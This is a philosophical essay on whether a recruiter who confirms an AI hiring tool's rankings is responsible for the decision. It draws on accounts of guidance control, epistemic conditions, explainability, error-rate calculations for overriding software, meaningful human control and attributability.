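Guidance control requires that the mechanism leading to an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. By "mechanism" Fischer means, roughly, the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis. We test whether the mechanism responds to reasons by keeping it the same and asking what the person would do if she had good reason to act differently. She must be able to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and act on them, although Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter requirement for recognising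 reasons than for acting on them. Accounts of meaningful human control over machines build on this idea of responsiveness to reasons.

This can make the test for acting on reasons fairly easy to pass. Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him in his house for ten years, though he would run outside if it caught fire. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Fred is responsible for staying in. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) says he is open to a stricter test that would excuse people like Fred.

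The mechanism must also be the person's own, because someone could produce a perfectly reasonable pattern of decisions in her by secretly stimulating her brain. Fischer and Ravizza say that she makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, and in their 1998 book they set three conditions for this:

- She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices and actions have effects in the world.
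- She accepts that she is a fair target of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, for how she uses this power in certain contexts.
- Her view of herself in these respects rests, in an appropriate way, on the evidence.

People usually come to see themselves this way gradually, as part of their moral education. A small boy knocks over his sister's tower, she cries, and everyone is cross with him. After enough episodes like this, he understands that he can cause such things and that people may reasonably mind. He doesn't have to say so, and Fischer points out that saying so wouldn't be enough, because the person must actually have the beliefs. Gogoshin distinguishes a general kind of taking responsibility, by which someone becomes a responsible agent at all, from a more active kind, by which someone takes on a particular thing.

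In Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, and once it is her own she doesn't have to take responsibility again for every action that comes from it. A recruiter who writes "I take full responsibility for this hire" at the bottom of a form is not taking responsibility in this sense, though her declaration may achieve something else.

Mele objects to the condition that people must see themselves as fair targets of such attitudes. He imagines Phil, a normal adult in every other way, who has come to believe on philosophical grounds that he is not a fair target. It would be strange if this change of belief freed Phil from responsibility. Fischer is willing to drop the condition, though he admits that the remaining two conditions would no longer capture what people ordinarily mean by taking responsibility.

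### Implanted values

Mele uses a well-known case to argue that where values come from can matter, even if nobody has to create their own. Ann is a philosopher who works all hours because, after long thought, she values philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth is just as able but has other interests, and the dean wants her to be more like Ann. One night, without Beth's knowledge, brainwashers replace her values with copies of Ann's. In the morning Beth finds that she wants to work all hours, thinks it over and heartily approves of the desire.

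Ann and Beth now have the same values and endorse them equally. By Frankfurt's test, both act on desires they identify with. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, and it is hard to disagree. Beth judges sincerely by standards she accepts, but they still seem to be the dean's.

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that determinism would excuse everyone. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He isn't acting under compulsion, he endorses his own desires, and he can respond to reasons. The cases differ in how he came to reason as he does:

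1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning strongly selfish and leads him to decide on murder.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would one day make this decision.
3. His community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had a normal upbringing, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

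Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so we have to excuse him in all of them, including the one where he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

One compatibilist reply, the structural one, looks only at how a person's mind is organised when he acts. If Frankfurt is right that identifying with a value is enough for responsibility, Beth is responsible for acting on her new values. So is Plum, provided the manipulation leaves him with a settled mind of his own and not just a string of outside impulses. Beth's responsibility is hard to accept on her first morning with the new values. It is easier to accept ten years later, if she has defended her working habits to others, lost a few friends over them and kept the habits. The structure of her desires may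 be much the same at both times, so something about the ten years seems to matter to her responsibility.

That favours a historical reply, on which it also matters how the person came to be as he is. Pereboom describes Fischer's version in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. Fischer excuses Plum when the neuroscientists intervene directly, because the mechanism they trigger isn't Plum's own. But he thinks Plum can be responsible if they only programmed him at the start of his life, just as people could be responsible in a world God had planned from the beginning.

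Fischer has a reason to draw the line where he does, since a man whom the neuroscientists programmed at birth has had years of acting, seeing how other people react and coming to understand himself as a fair target for those reactions. But the neuroscientists may have foreseen all of those years when they chose the program. Anyone who thinks Plum has an excuse because others fixed the outcome in advance will probably still think so if the outcome took forty years to come about.

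Reviewers can leave part of this dispute unsettled. If Pereboom is right, everyone is excused from basic-desert blame, including both the recruiter who reads every file and the one who only clicks to approve. If Fischer is right, the excuse depends on how a person acquired their standards, and someone who got theirs from a software update might seem to have a good excuse.

### What produces the recruiter's decision?

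Unlike Beth, the recruiter still has her own values. She wants gender balance and is wary of workaholics, and she could object to the ranking on those grounds. Beth has lost the values that would have led her to object to her new ones. If the recruiter has an excuse, it is that the ranking may not have come from her values at all.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, this depends on what we count as the mechanism. It might be only her habit of opening the list, glancing at the first name and confirming it if nothing looks wrong, or it might be a larger process that includes the software's evaluation function. Fischer's rough definition of a mechanism as a "way" allows both answers, and they give different results.

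Taken on its own, her habit of confirming the first applicant leaves her responsive to reasons for distrusting the list, but hardly at all to reasons for preferring one good applicant to another. She would presumably stop if the first file mentioned a conviction for fraud, and she might stop if a newspaper reported that the software marked women down. But if the fourth applicant were clearly better than the first, she would still confirm the first, because her habit doesn't involve comparing them. If she is so used to clicking that only an obvious absurdity would stop her, such as a first name on the list that couldn't be an applicant's, she is in much the same position as Fred, who leaves his house only when it is on fire.

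The larger process does compare applicants, and its ranking responds to facts about them. When experience had a weight of 0.7, applicant A beat applicant B by 7.1 to 6.2, but with two more marks for experience, B would have won by 7.6 to 7.1. If their marks stayed the same but the job changed so that skills mattered much more, there would be a good reason to prefer B, but the ranking would still put A first until somebody changed the weights. Within the larger process, only the recruiter could respond to that reason, and she doesn't know the weights.

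Not knowing exactly how the software works can't settle whether the larger process is the recruiter's own, because nobody knows how their own brain produces a hunch. An experienced interviewer may be unable to say why a candidate worries her, but she has had years to find out which of her worries were justified, and other people have blamed her when she got it wrong. In her first week with the software, a recruiter has only the supplier's word for it. After two years of using it, checking its rankings against her own reading of the candidates and following how the new employees turned out, she has experience similar to the interviewer's.

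So a way of deciding that includes software could perhaps become a person's own, as gradually as her unaided judgment did. I'd be wrong to call a colleague's thinking part of mine just because I took his advice, but if I add up marks on a calculator, the calculator does seem to be part of how I reached the total. The difference is that I decided what to add up. The recruiter in our case didn't decide what the software should calculate and hasn't studied its results, so her use of it is closer to taking advice. The decision to rely on the list comes from a mechanism of her own, but the order of the names does not.

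Whether she can escape responsibility by denying it also depends on what we count as the mechanism. Suppose she sincerely believes that the software makes the decisions and that nobody should blame her for them. If confirming a name is an exercise of her ordinary practical reasoning, she made that reasoning her own long ago, and her belief about the software doesn't change that. But if deciding with software is a new kind of mechanism, then under the original three conditions her belief would prevent her from owning it, even if she had poor grounds for that belief. Her case would then be like Phil's, except that her belief is more convenient for her. This is another reason to drop the condition about being a fair target.

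### An imported function and an upbringing

People don't write the standards they get from their upbringing either. One difference between these standards and an imported evaluation function is that they are integrated with the rest of a person's outlook. The recruiter's wariness of workaholics is connected to much else in her life, such as how she runs her team and when she goes home. It can conflict with her liking for a good work ethic, and she will notice when it does, because the same applicant will both attract and worry her. The software's weight on experience has no such connections. If the supplier changed it from 0.7 to 0.4 overnight, nothing else in her outlook would change, and she might not notice.

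The standards also differ in how open they are to revision. Wolf's sane person can find fault with what her parents taught her. An evaluation function fitted to the decisions of prejudiced recruiters is a little like JoJo, in that its standards come from bad examples and it has no way to recognise them as bad. The recruiter using it can recognise prejudice, but only if she gets to see it. Herbert, the HR manager who unknowingly followed a biased recommendation, may have been sane in Wolf's sense and still had no opportunity to assess the standards behind it.

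Gogoshin cites the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who holds that responding to moral reasons is a social skill that people need feedback to develop and keep. A recruiter who chooses badly using her own standards hears about it from managers, colleagues and angry applicants, and may judge differently next time. If she chose badly by following the software, she hears the same complaints, but what she learns won't change the software's weights unless she can pass it on to someone who will act on it.

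These differences are matters of degree, and they don't always favour upbringing. Some people grow up in closed communities where nobody questions what they are taught, and keep the same prejudices for life. A company could show its recruiters the software's weights and let them debate and change these every few months. After several years of this, even a recruiter who joined long after the software was in place might have a real share in the standards it uses to rank people. Similarly, a new referee has to recall the offside rule, which others wrote, and apply it, but an experienced one just sees that the player is offside.

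An imported function is also easier to question than an upbringing. Children can't refuse their upbringing, and what they learn from it often seems like common sense. The recruiter knows that the ranking came from outside. Strawson observes that a person can see a trait as alien only if she identifies with other traits she has, and the recruiter has such traits from which to judge the ranking. Even if her employer insists on the software, she can ask what it rewards, or read the fourth file. She therefore has less excuse for relying on the ranking unthinkingly than for relying on a prejudice she picked up at four, although the prejudice would be more truly her own.

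## What must the reviewer know and be able to change?

If a pilot collapsed in mid-flight, an untrained passenger could pull any lever in the cockpit, and one of them might save the plane. But nobody would blame her for not pulling it, because she had no way of knowing which one it was. The permissive thesis, that the power to reject an output is enough to make someone responsible, does not account for this problem. The recruiter can strike any name off her list, but she may know as little about which name to strike as the passenger knows about the levers.

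The passenger doesn't meet the epistemic condition. As Baum and colleagues describe it, a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is aware, or in a position to be aware, of things such as what she is doing, its likely consequences, its moral significance and her alternatives. Because being in a position to be aware is enough to meet the condition, people can't escape responsibility just by not looking. If the recruiter has a free hour and the fourth applicant's file is one click away, she is in a position to know what it contains, whether or not she opens it. But if nothing she can open shows why the software ranked that applicant fourth, she isn't in a position to know the reason.

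A reviewer can be responsible for a decision without completely understanding the software. Drivers are responsible for braking too late even though few could explain how brakes work, because they know what the pedal does and roughly how long the car takes to stop. Baum and colleagues argue that someone reviewing a recommendation often needs to know more, including the reasons behind the recommendation.

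### When the reviewer disagrees

Herbert, the HR manager who unknowingly followed a biased recommendation, had no view of his own about April. Baum and colleagues also consider what happens if he has one. He reads the top ten applications himself and puts April among his best three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, some time working abroad and a foreign language that would be useful in the job. Then he finds that the software's top three doesn't include her. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the software, but he knows that such systems can have hidden faults and biases. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

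1. Herbert's reasons for keeping April are good but not conclusive, so he could reasonably change his mind.
2. The software may have left her out because of a fault or a bias. It may also have picked up something he missed, such as that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.
3. Without the reasons behind the recommendation, he can't tell which of these is true.
4. So his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her, and he can't tell which choice serves his aim of finding the best person.
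5. He therefore isn't in a position to know whether he would be wronging April by dropping her or harming the company by keeping her.
6. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions, so Herbert isn't directly responsible for this one.

The argument holds even if Herbert has bad intentions. If he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he still couldn't tell whether dropping April would help him do it.

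Software can improve a reviewer's decisions only by sometimes giving her a reason to change her mind, and she then needs to know what that reason is. Baum and colleagues consider the objection that reviewers and software will usually agree. They reply that if a reviewer can decide well only when she agrees with the software, she gains nothing from it and the company gains nothing from her.

It is less clear that Herbert bears no responsibility if his choice is arbitrary. A driver who can't see past a parked lorry and pulls out anyway doesn't know she is about to hit a cyclist, but she knows she might, and we blame her if she does. Herbert knows he might be discriminating against April if he drops her, and he could keep four people in the running or ask a colleague to read the files. Baum and colleagues accept that suspicion matters, since they think an explanation pointing to April's college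 and postcode would help to make Herbert responsible. A bare disagreement gives him weaker grounds for suspicion, but he still seems to bear some responsibility for taking the chance.

### Disagreements of fact and disagreements of relation

If Herbert did have the software's reasons, he could find out what the disagreement was about. Baum and colleagues call it a disagreement of fact when the reviewer and the software start from different information, or differ in how certain they take the same information to be. In a disagreement of relation, they start from the same facts, but those facts count for different things or have different weights.

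Applicants A and B from the earlier example show the difference. A came first when experience had a weight of 0.7. Suppose the recruiter notices that the software missed B's apprenticeship, which should earn B two more marks for experience and put B first. This is a disagreement of fact, which she can settle by checking the file. If she instead accepts all the marks but thinks skills should count for more in this job, her disagreement is one of relation, and checking the file won't settle it.

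A fact can also cancel the force of another fact. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, April got into Yale because her mother paid a bribe. Herbert and the software both stop counting her Yale degree in her favour. The software also counts the bribe against her, as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples in this example, counts it in her favour, because a family that can bribe Yale must be rich and well connected. Suppose he learns only that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He can't tell whether the bribe just cancelled the value of her degree, which he accepts, or also counted against her, which he doesn't. So Baum and colleagues want an explanation to give the main considerations, the role each played and how strong it was. With that explanation, Herbert can change his mind or keep his view for a reason, and he will be responsible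 for the result either way, even if his reason is bad.

### What explanations can supply now

Herbert needs what philosophers call motivating reasons, the considerations that led to a decision, whether or not they were good. Normative reasons are facts that really count in favour of it. If someone was ranked first because of a false entry for a degree, the degree was a motivating reason but not a normative one. Baum and colleagues apply the term "motivating reasons" to software only to mean information that played a certain part in producing the output, and they don't suggest that the software is aware of anything.

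This information is hard to find, because a neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reason, or nothing that a person could follow. A common method called LIME builds a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar cases, and explains that model instead. With pictures, it highlights the areas that mattered most. If it highlights a giraffe's neck, the classifier is probably working, but if it highlights the snow behind a wolf, the classifier has learned to recognise the wrong thing. Baum and colleagues point out that people's explanations of their own actions are approximations too.

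However, every approximation method involves choices. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that explanation methods contain assumptions about whether an explanation exists and how we could come to know it, and that small technical changes to a method can alter these assumptions considerably. A recruiter who uses an explanation to check the ranking therefore relies on further assumptions that she didn't write.

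*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels at which people might challenge a decision, and concludes that such explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the lowest two. They can't show that the decision misjudged what the facts about the person warranted. Other evidence can support a higher level of challenge, such as evidence that several equally good models disagree about the case. The paper is about the people affected by decisions, and a recruiter has more to go on because she can compare the applicants' files. But if she had only the explanation, she would presumably face the same limit. It would be more useful for her to learn that half of a set of equally accurate models put B first, because that would show her that the order of A and B depended on which model the company happened to buy.

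Explanations can be much better when somebody has written the rules down. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that checks whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A formal logic program derives the answer from the trial's criteria, instead of a language model simply asserting one. The output includes the decision, the steps that led to it, the assumptions it depends on, and the conditions that would reverse it. Suppose a trial excludes anyone who had chemotherapy in the past month. If a patient's record mentions chemotherapy but gives no date, the system might assume that she had it within that month. A doctor who knows the date can correct the assumption and run the check again, which gives her more control than a reject button would.

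It is an excellent way to settle disagreements of fact, but the doctor couldn't use it to determine whether a month was the right period. It also needs criteria that someone has already spelled out, and a ranking that imitates past recruiters has none.

### When the software is usually right

Even without any reasons, the recruiter might have good grounds for taking one side in a disagreement. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an applicant meets the minimum requirements for a job. The software is right in 95 per cent of cases, and the recruiter, working alone, in 85 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the fact that one of them is wrong about a case doesn't make it any more or less likely that the other is. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

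- Software right, recruiter wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425
- Software wrong, recruiter right: 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425

These add up to 0.185, so the recruiter and the software disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases, and the software is right in 0.1425 / 0.185, or about 77 per cent, of those. If the recruiter overrides it every time they disagree, the final answers are her own and 85 per cent are right. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, 90 per cent are right, and if she never overrides it, 95 per cent are. A reviewer who sees no reasons for the software's answers, and has no other way to tell when it is wrong, does best by never overriding it.

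Herbert's choice wouldn't have to be arbitrary if he knew figures like these. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, but add that the two records may be equally good or unknown. This is a real difficulty in hiring, because a company has records only for the people it hired.

The calculation also implies that the recruiter doesn't work as a safeguard, because the company would get the same answers without her. The problem is worse if her errors and the software's are correlated. For example, both might overrate candidates with well-written CVs. The table shows what happens as more of their mistakes fall on the same cases, with the software's accuracy fixed at 95 per cent and hers at 85.

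| Both wrong | They disagree | Software right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% of cases (independent errors) | 18.5% of cases | 77% | 99.1% |
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 100% | 94.4% |

In the last row, she makes every mistake the software makes, plus some of her own, so overriding it would always be wrong. When she agreed with the software, its answer would be slightly less likely to be right than its answers are overall. Even if they were never both wrong, the software would be right in 75 per cent of disagreements, so no pattern of errors makes it worthwhile to override the software every time they disagree.

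Overriding the software can be worthwhile when the reviewer knows something that isn't in its data. For example, the software might reject an applicant because his college isn't on a list of recognised ones, when she knows that the college changed its name last year. Suppose, again with independent errors, that she has such information in 40 per cent of the disagreements in which the software is wrong, and that similar information misleads her in 4 per cent of those in which it is right. In 10,000 cases, the software is wrong in 425 disagreements and right in 1,425. If she overrides it only when she has such information, she corrects 170 mistakes and makes 57 new ones, raising overall accuracy from 95 to just over 96 per cent.

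The recruiter might also know which kinds of case the software is bad at. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. A classifier with a high success rate labels it as very probably a dog. She doesn't know that the classifier achieved this rate on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, so it could easily mistake a wolf in a green field for a dog. The recruiter's software might similarly be right about 95 per cent of applicants overall but only 70 per cent of those with foreign qualifications. If the recruiter is right about 85 per cent of that group, and the errors are still independent, then she is right in about 71 per cent of their disagreements about it and should override the software. To do this she would need to know where the software was weak, but not its reasons for any particular answer.

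The calculation so far treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that rejecting a qualified applicant is nine times as bad as interviewing an unqualified one. Suppose also that half of all applicants are qualified, and that the reviewer and the software each err as often on qualified applicants as on unqualified ones. If the software's answer is no and hers is yes, the applicant has a 23 per cent chance of being qualified. She is probably wrong, but she should still offer the interview, because interviewing is the better choice whenever that chance is above 10 per cent.

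Disagreement is also useful if she can do something other than accept or override. If her errors are independent of the software's, she is right in 85 per cent of the cases it gets wrong, so the disagreements contain 85 per cent of its mistakes. If she could send the cases where they disagree to a colleague for a careful reading, she would be a useful safeguard even without seeing the software's reasons. This weakens the claim by Baum and colleagues that the reviewer and the software gain nothing from each other unless she has an explanation. A "not sure" button for referring cases might give her more control over the result than a "reject" button.

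### Deferring for a reason

The recruiter isn't being thoughtless if she follows the software because it is right more often than she is. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. They then let the directive replace their own weighing instead of treating it as one more consideration. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator but keep acting on their own view of the merits have missed the point of arbitration. Raz was writing mainly about law and government, but the recruiter's case is similar. She would probably make more mistakes if she treated the software's answer as one consideration among many and overrode it whenever she felt strongly.

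Someone who defers in this way can still watch for certain errors. In an example adapted from Raz, a person adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a total that ends in a half. Anybody can see that this total is wrong, even if it is only slightly out, whereas a whole-number total could be out by thousands and nobody would notice without doing the sum again. The recruiter can likewise reject a top-ranked applicant who lacks a legally required licence, but she can't detect a bad ranking of good applicants this way, even though it could be a much bigger mistake.

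So deferring can be a reasoned judgment, and the recruiter is answerable for it. But if a rejected applicant asks why the first name was chosen, the recruiter can defend only her reliance on the software. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a related distinction between justifying the use of a model as a whole and contesting a single decision. Experts justify the model's use by documenting, testing and monitoring it, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done this properly. The recruiter can pass on this assurance, but the applicant will not learn from it what was wrong with his application.

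Raz's defender could say that this is good enough. On his account, directives should rest on the reasons that already apply to the people who follow them. If the recruiter has good grounds to think that the software meets this standard, she can vouch that good reasons exist without knowing what they are, as a family doctor does when she passes on a radiologist's opinion that a bone isn't broken. This works when everyone agrees on what would make the answer right, as they do about a broken bone, where later scans will show how often the radiologist is mistaken. But if the software is 95 per cent accurate at predicting managers' ratings, its record gives the recruiter a reason to defer to it about ratings, not about whether the company ought to hire the person with the highest one. She still has to judge whether ratings were the right thing to predict.

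The recruiter can still be blamed for the outcome even if she is answerable only for relying on the software. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the method is random, so she has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the result and can't blame the coin. She has no reasons to give for the verdict, but she chose to decide without any. The recruiter's reliance on the software is much more sensible, but if she has no idea how good the software is, she knows less about her method than the person with the coin does.

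### Meaningful human control

The remaining condition is control. Fischer's account of guidance control explains how one person can meet it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that account to people and machines acting together. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what it was. They argue that involving a person isn't enough, because she may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, or may lack the information or ability to respond properly. They therefore set two conditions for meaningful human control.

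The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. It borrows from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. We apply the condition to a machine by asking what it would do if those reasons or facts were different. A classifier that uses snow to tell wolves from huskies fails, even if it has labelled every picture correctly so far, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

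The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Suppose the developers of the hiring software know that it is unreliable for people changing careers, but assume that recruiters will catch the mistakes. The recruiters accept that hiring is their responsibility, but believe that the software works for everyone. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap.

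These conditions don't always support holding the reviewer responsible. A system can be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently tracks the reasons of others, such as designers or legislators. So the head of personnel, who chose what the hiring software should predict and studied its failures, could have meaningful control over it, while the recruiter who confirms each name has hardly any.

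Control also depends on whether a system responds to a person's longer-term goals as well as their immediate intentions. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) rank reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. A driver's intention to steer right is a proximal reason, and her plan to get home safely is a distal one. They discuss a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his proximal intentions. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car had no way to act on that when he stopped paying attention, such as slowing down and pulling over after he ignored its warnings.

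A hiring system with a working reject button resembles that car. It responds when the recruiter removes a name, but it may do nothing to give her the balanced team she wants. She could confirm sensible rankings for ten vacancies in a year and end up with ten people who think alike. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a similar problem with an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but most of them affect students, whom the head is committed to supporting. The paper recommends setting out such commitments before the system starts work, then inspecting the pattern of results and revising the instructions. By the same reasoning, changing one output at a time wouldn't be enough for the recruiter. She would also need some say over the evaluation function, or at least a regular look at whom it had favoured over the year.

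### Whose reasons, and which?

The tracking condition leaves open which reasons a system should respond to. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that writers on meaningful human control have tended to mean motivating reasons, or related states such as intentions and plans, when they should mean normative reasons. In his example, a woman takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain. She has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason. If software learned that a recruiter disliked foreign surnames and ranked applicants with such names lower, it would be tracking the recruiter's motivating reasons. On Veluwenkamp's view, it wouldn't be under meaningful human control, because a foreign surname is no reason to reject anyone.

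That seems right as a standard for designing software, but it is an awkward test of responsibility, because a prejudiced recruiter who gets exactly the ranking she wants is surely responsible for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this view of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon to carry out an unlawful attack. For them, the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to his reasons, bad as they are. Veluwenkamp could perhaps answer that the commander and the recruiter are responsible because they themselves could have responded to better reasons, whatever their equipment did, but then the system's responsiveness isn't what makes them responsible.

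Veluwenkamp himself raises a further problem. Some philosophers think that normative reasons can be the same for everyone. Many consequentialists, for example, hold that anybody has a reason to bring about whatever would make the world better. If the software responds to reasons of this kind, they belong to the recruiter no more than to the developer or a passer-by, so we can't work out who is responsible from the fact that the software tracks them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* replies that people have some reasons because of their roles. Everyone may have reason to want fair hiring, but the recruiter has a particular duty to treat these applicants fairly because it is her job. This narrows down who could be responsible, though the head of personnel and the software's supplier may well have duties of fairness towards the same applicants.

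Sometimes the relevant reasons don't favour either option. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that such cases create difficulties for both tracking and tracing. For example, one applicant might calm the team down and another might liven it up, and nothing the recruiter cares about makes either the better choice. If the software ranks the calming applicant first, the ranking neither follows her reasons nor goes against them. Had she chosen herself, she might have decided that the team needed livening up this year. She gives up that choice when she confirms the list, very likely without noticing she had one.

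### Choosing not to find out

A drunk driver may be too drunk to know or control what he is doing when he crashes. We still blame him, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers say his responsibility traces back to that choice. The same can be true of someone who acts in ignorance. Suppose the supplier of the hiring software sends the recruiter a report on its weaknesses, and she deletes it unread because she suspects it will make more work for her. A year later, she confirms a list that wrongly ranks a career changer eleventh. Nothing on the screen looks odd, and she has long forgotten the report. Her ignorance is culpable, so it doesn't excuse her.

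Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft have systems that steer them away from collisions. A pilot has no time in an emergency to examine how such a system works, so she is supposed to check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do, or have someone check it for her. If she could have done this but didn't, and the system later stops her from acting as she should, she may be to blame for a collision because of the missed check. They think that users generally have a duty to make such checks, and that designers have a duty not to make them impossible or unreasonably difficult. But a pilot also has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their job, that person may be to blame instead.

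The report on the software's weaknesses must also have been worth reading. If it had wrongly stated that the software worked well for everyone, the recruiter would have confirmed the same list even after studying every page. She could be blamed for deleting the report, but hardly for what happened to the applicant. Baum and colleagues say Herbert's ignorance isn't culpable because he had good reason to trust the accreditation. They add that if nobody had taught him that such systems can discriminate, someone else may be to blame for failing to prepare him for his job.

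Babushkina is stricter with users. She thinks that people who make decisions with AI have a duty to evaluate their reasons for believing its output. They remain free and can get the relevant information, so they may be to blame if they let their own knowledge decay, unless someone deceived or forced them. The recruiter can find out more than she does now. But the weights may be a trade secret, and it seems harsh to blame her for not knowing them if no one would tell her.

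A philosophical argument also supports being more lenient with everyone. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if she is to blame for being ignorant. If she didn't realise that she ought to find out more, that was ignorance too, and she is to blame for it only if it resulted from an earlier fault. She is therefore to blame only if these faults trace back to a point where she knowingly did wrong. The recruiter who deleted the report to save herself work may have done so. One who never wondered whether the software had weaknesses probably didn't, and on this view she has an excuse.

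Saying that the question never occurred to her is a strange excuse for a recruiter, since it favours people who care too little about the applicants to think of it. The epistemic condition includes the words "should have known" for such cases. A recruiter's job includes taking care over whom she rejects, and any recruiter who took that seriously would at some point ask how well the software chooses. If she asks and the supplier refuses to tell her, she still doesn't know whom the software treats badly, but she is now aware of the gap. If her employer lets her choose whether to use the software, she can't keep confirming its lists and claim that she never thought about the question.

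## Is endorsing someone else's standards enough to make a decision one's own?

Suppose the supplier now tells the recruiter that the software predicts first-year ratings, gives experience a weight of 0.7 and skills 0.3, and does badly with career changers. She also has time to read the files, and nobody minds if she overrides the ranking. She knows what she is doing and has control over it, so people can fairly blame her if she confirms a bad choice. But the decision may still not be hers in the way it would have been if she had compared the applicants herself. She may know how much weight the software gives experience without having an opinion on whether that weight is right.

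### What a decision shows about a person

Gary Watson's account of attributability explains why her opinion might matter. On his view, people show what they value through the ends they adopt, and we can judge their virtues and vices on that basis without having any complaint against them. In one of his examples, someone betrays her own ideals by choosing a dull but secure job over a riskier one that would have meant more to her. We may think her timid, but she hasn't wronged us, and it would be odd to demand an apology.

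A click alone is little evidence of why someone confirmed a choice. One recruiter confirms applicant A because she thinks experience matters most. Another thinks experience is overrated but confirms the same applicant because she wants to go home. Only the first has shown a preference for experience, since the second didn't care enough about the order to change it.

On Watson's account, people need only adopt their ends, not invent them. A nurse who believes in treating the sickest patients first can express her own values by following that rule, even if it was in place before she arrived.

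Angela Smith thinks that we are answerable for whatever reflects our evaluative judgments, even if those judgments are not conscious or chosen. Her best-known example is a person who forgets a close friend's birthday. Nobody decides to forget a birthday, but the friend may reasonably be hurt, because people tend to remember what matters to them. If the person forgot because she had a concussion, her forgetting reflects no judgment about the friend, so she has nothing to justify.

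On this view, a recruiter who has read about the weights and never formed an opinion on them is still answerable for her indifference, because it reflects a judgment about how much it matters whether she compares people properly. That doesn't make the 0.7 weight her own standard. An applicant who lost the job because of it could accuse her of not caring how much experience counted, but not of overvaluing it, though he might well find the indifference worse.

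### Agreeing with the software by accident

Zeiser applies Watson's idea to decision software. He says an attributability gap occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and that the person making it hasn't endorsed as her own. The tool may have every fact right and still make the decision less hers, because it weighs those facts differently than she would have.

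The words "significant influence" imply that the same recruiter, using the same software, can have a gap for one vacancy and none for the next. If one applicant is best on every criterion, the recruiter doesn't need an opinion on the weights. But whether she has accepted the weights matters a great deal when she is choosing between applicants A and B, whose order depends on them.

Zeiser also denies that accidental agreement is enough. Suppose the recruiter would have chosen a weight of 0.7 herself, but has never looked at the software's weights or thought about her own. The software's weight matches her values only by luck, and her values don't affect which candidate she confirms. If the supplier changed the weight to 0.4, B would come first and she would confirm B just as readily.

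Agreement about a particular applicant shows even less. If the recruiter would give experience a weight of 0.6 and the software gives it 0.9, both rank A above B. But suppose applicant C scores 6 for experience and 9 for skills, where A scores 8 and 5. C beats A by 7.2 to 6.8 under the recruiter's weights, while A beats C by 7.7 to 6.3 under the software's. She could agree with the software about applicants like A and B for months before one like C applied.

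Zeiser supports the need for endorsement with an intuition from the philosopher Robin Zheng's work on implicit bias. Two people might treat others unfairly because of a bias they don't know they have. One would endorse the bias if she found out about it, and the other would be horrified. The unfair behaviour is clearly attributable to the first person, but perhaps not to the second.

This seems to prove too much, however. The recruiter who would have chosen 0.7 would also endorse the software's weight if she found out about it, so by the same test the decision should already be hers. The best reply is probably that an implicit bias operates in a person's own mind, so we only need to ask whether that person endorses it. The software's weight operates outside the recruiter's mind, so something has to connect it to her, and an agreement she has never noticed can't do that.

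### Closing the gap

Zeiser proposes three remedies. One is to let the software report only information and leave the value judgments to the person. This helps, although even information depends on some value judgments. The other two are to let the person endorse the software's values or change them.

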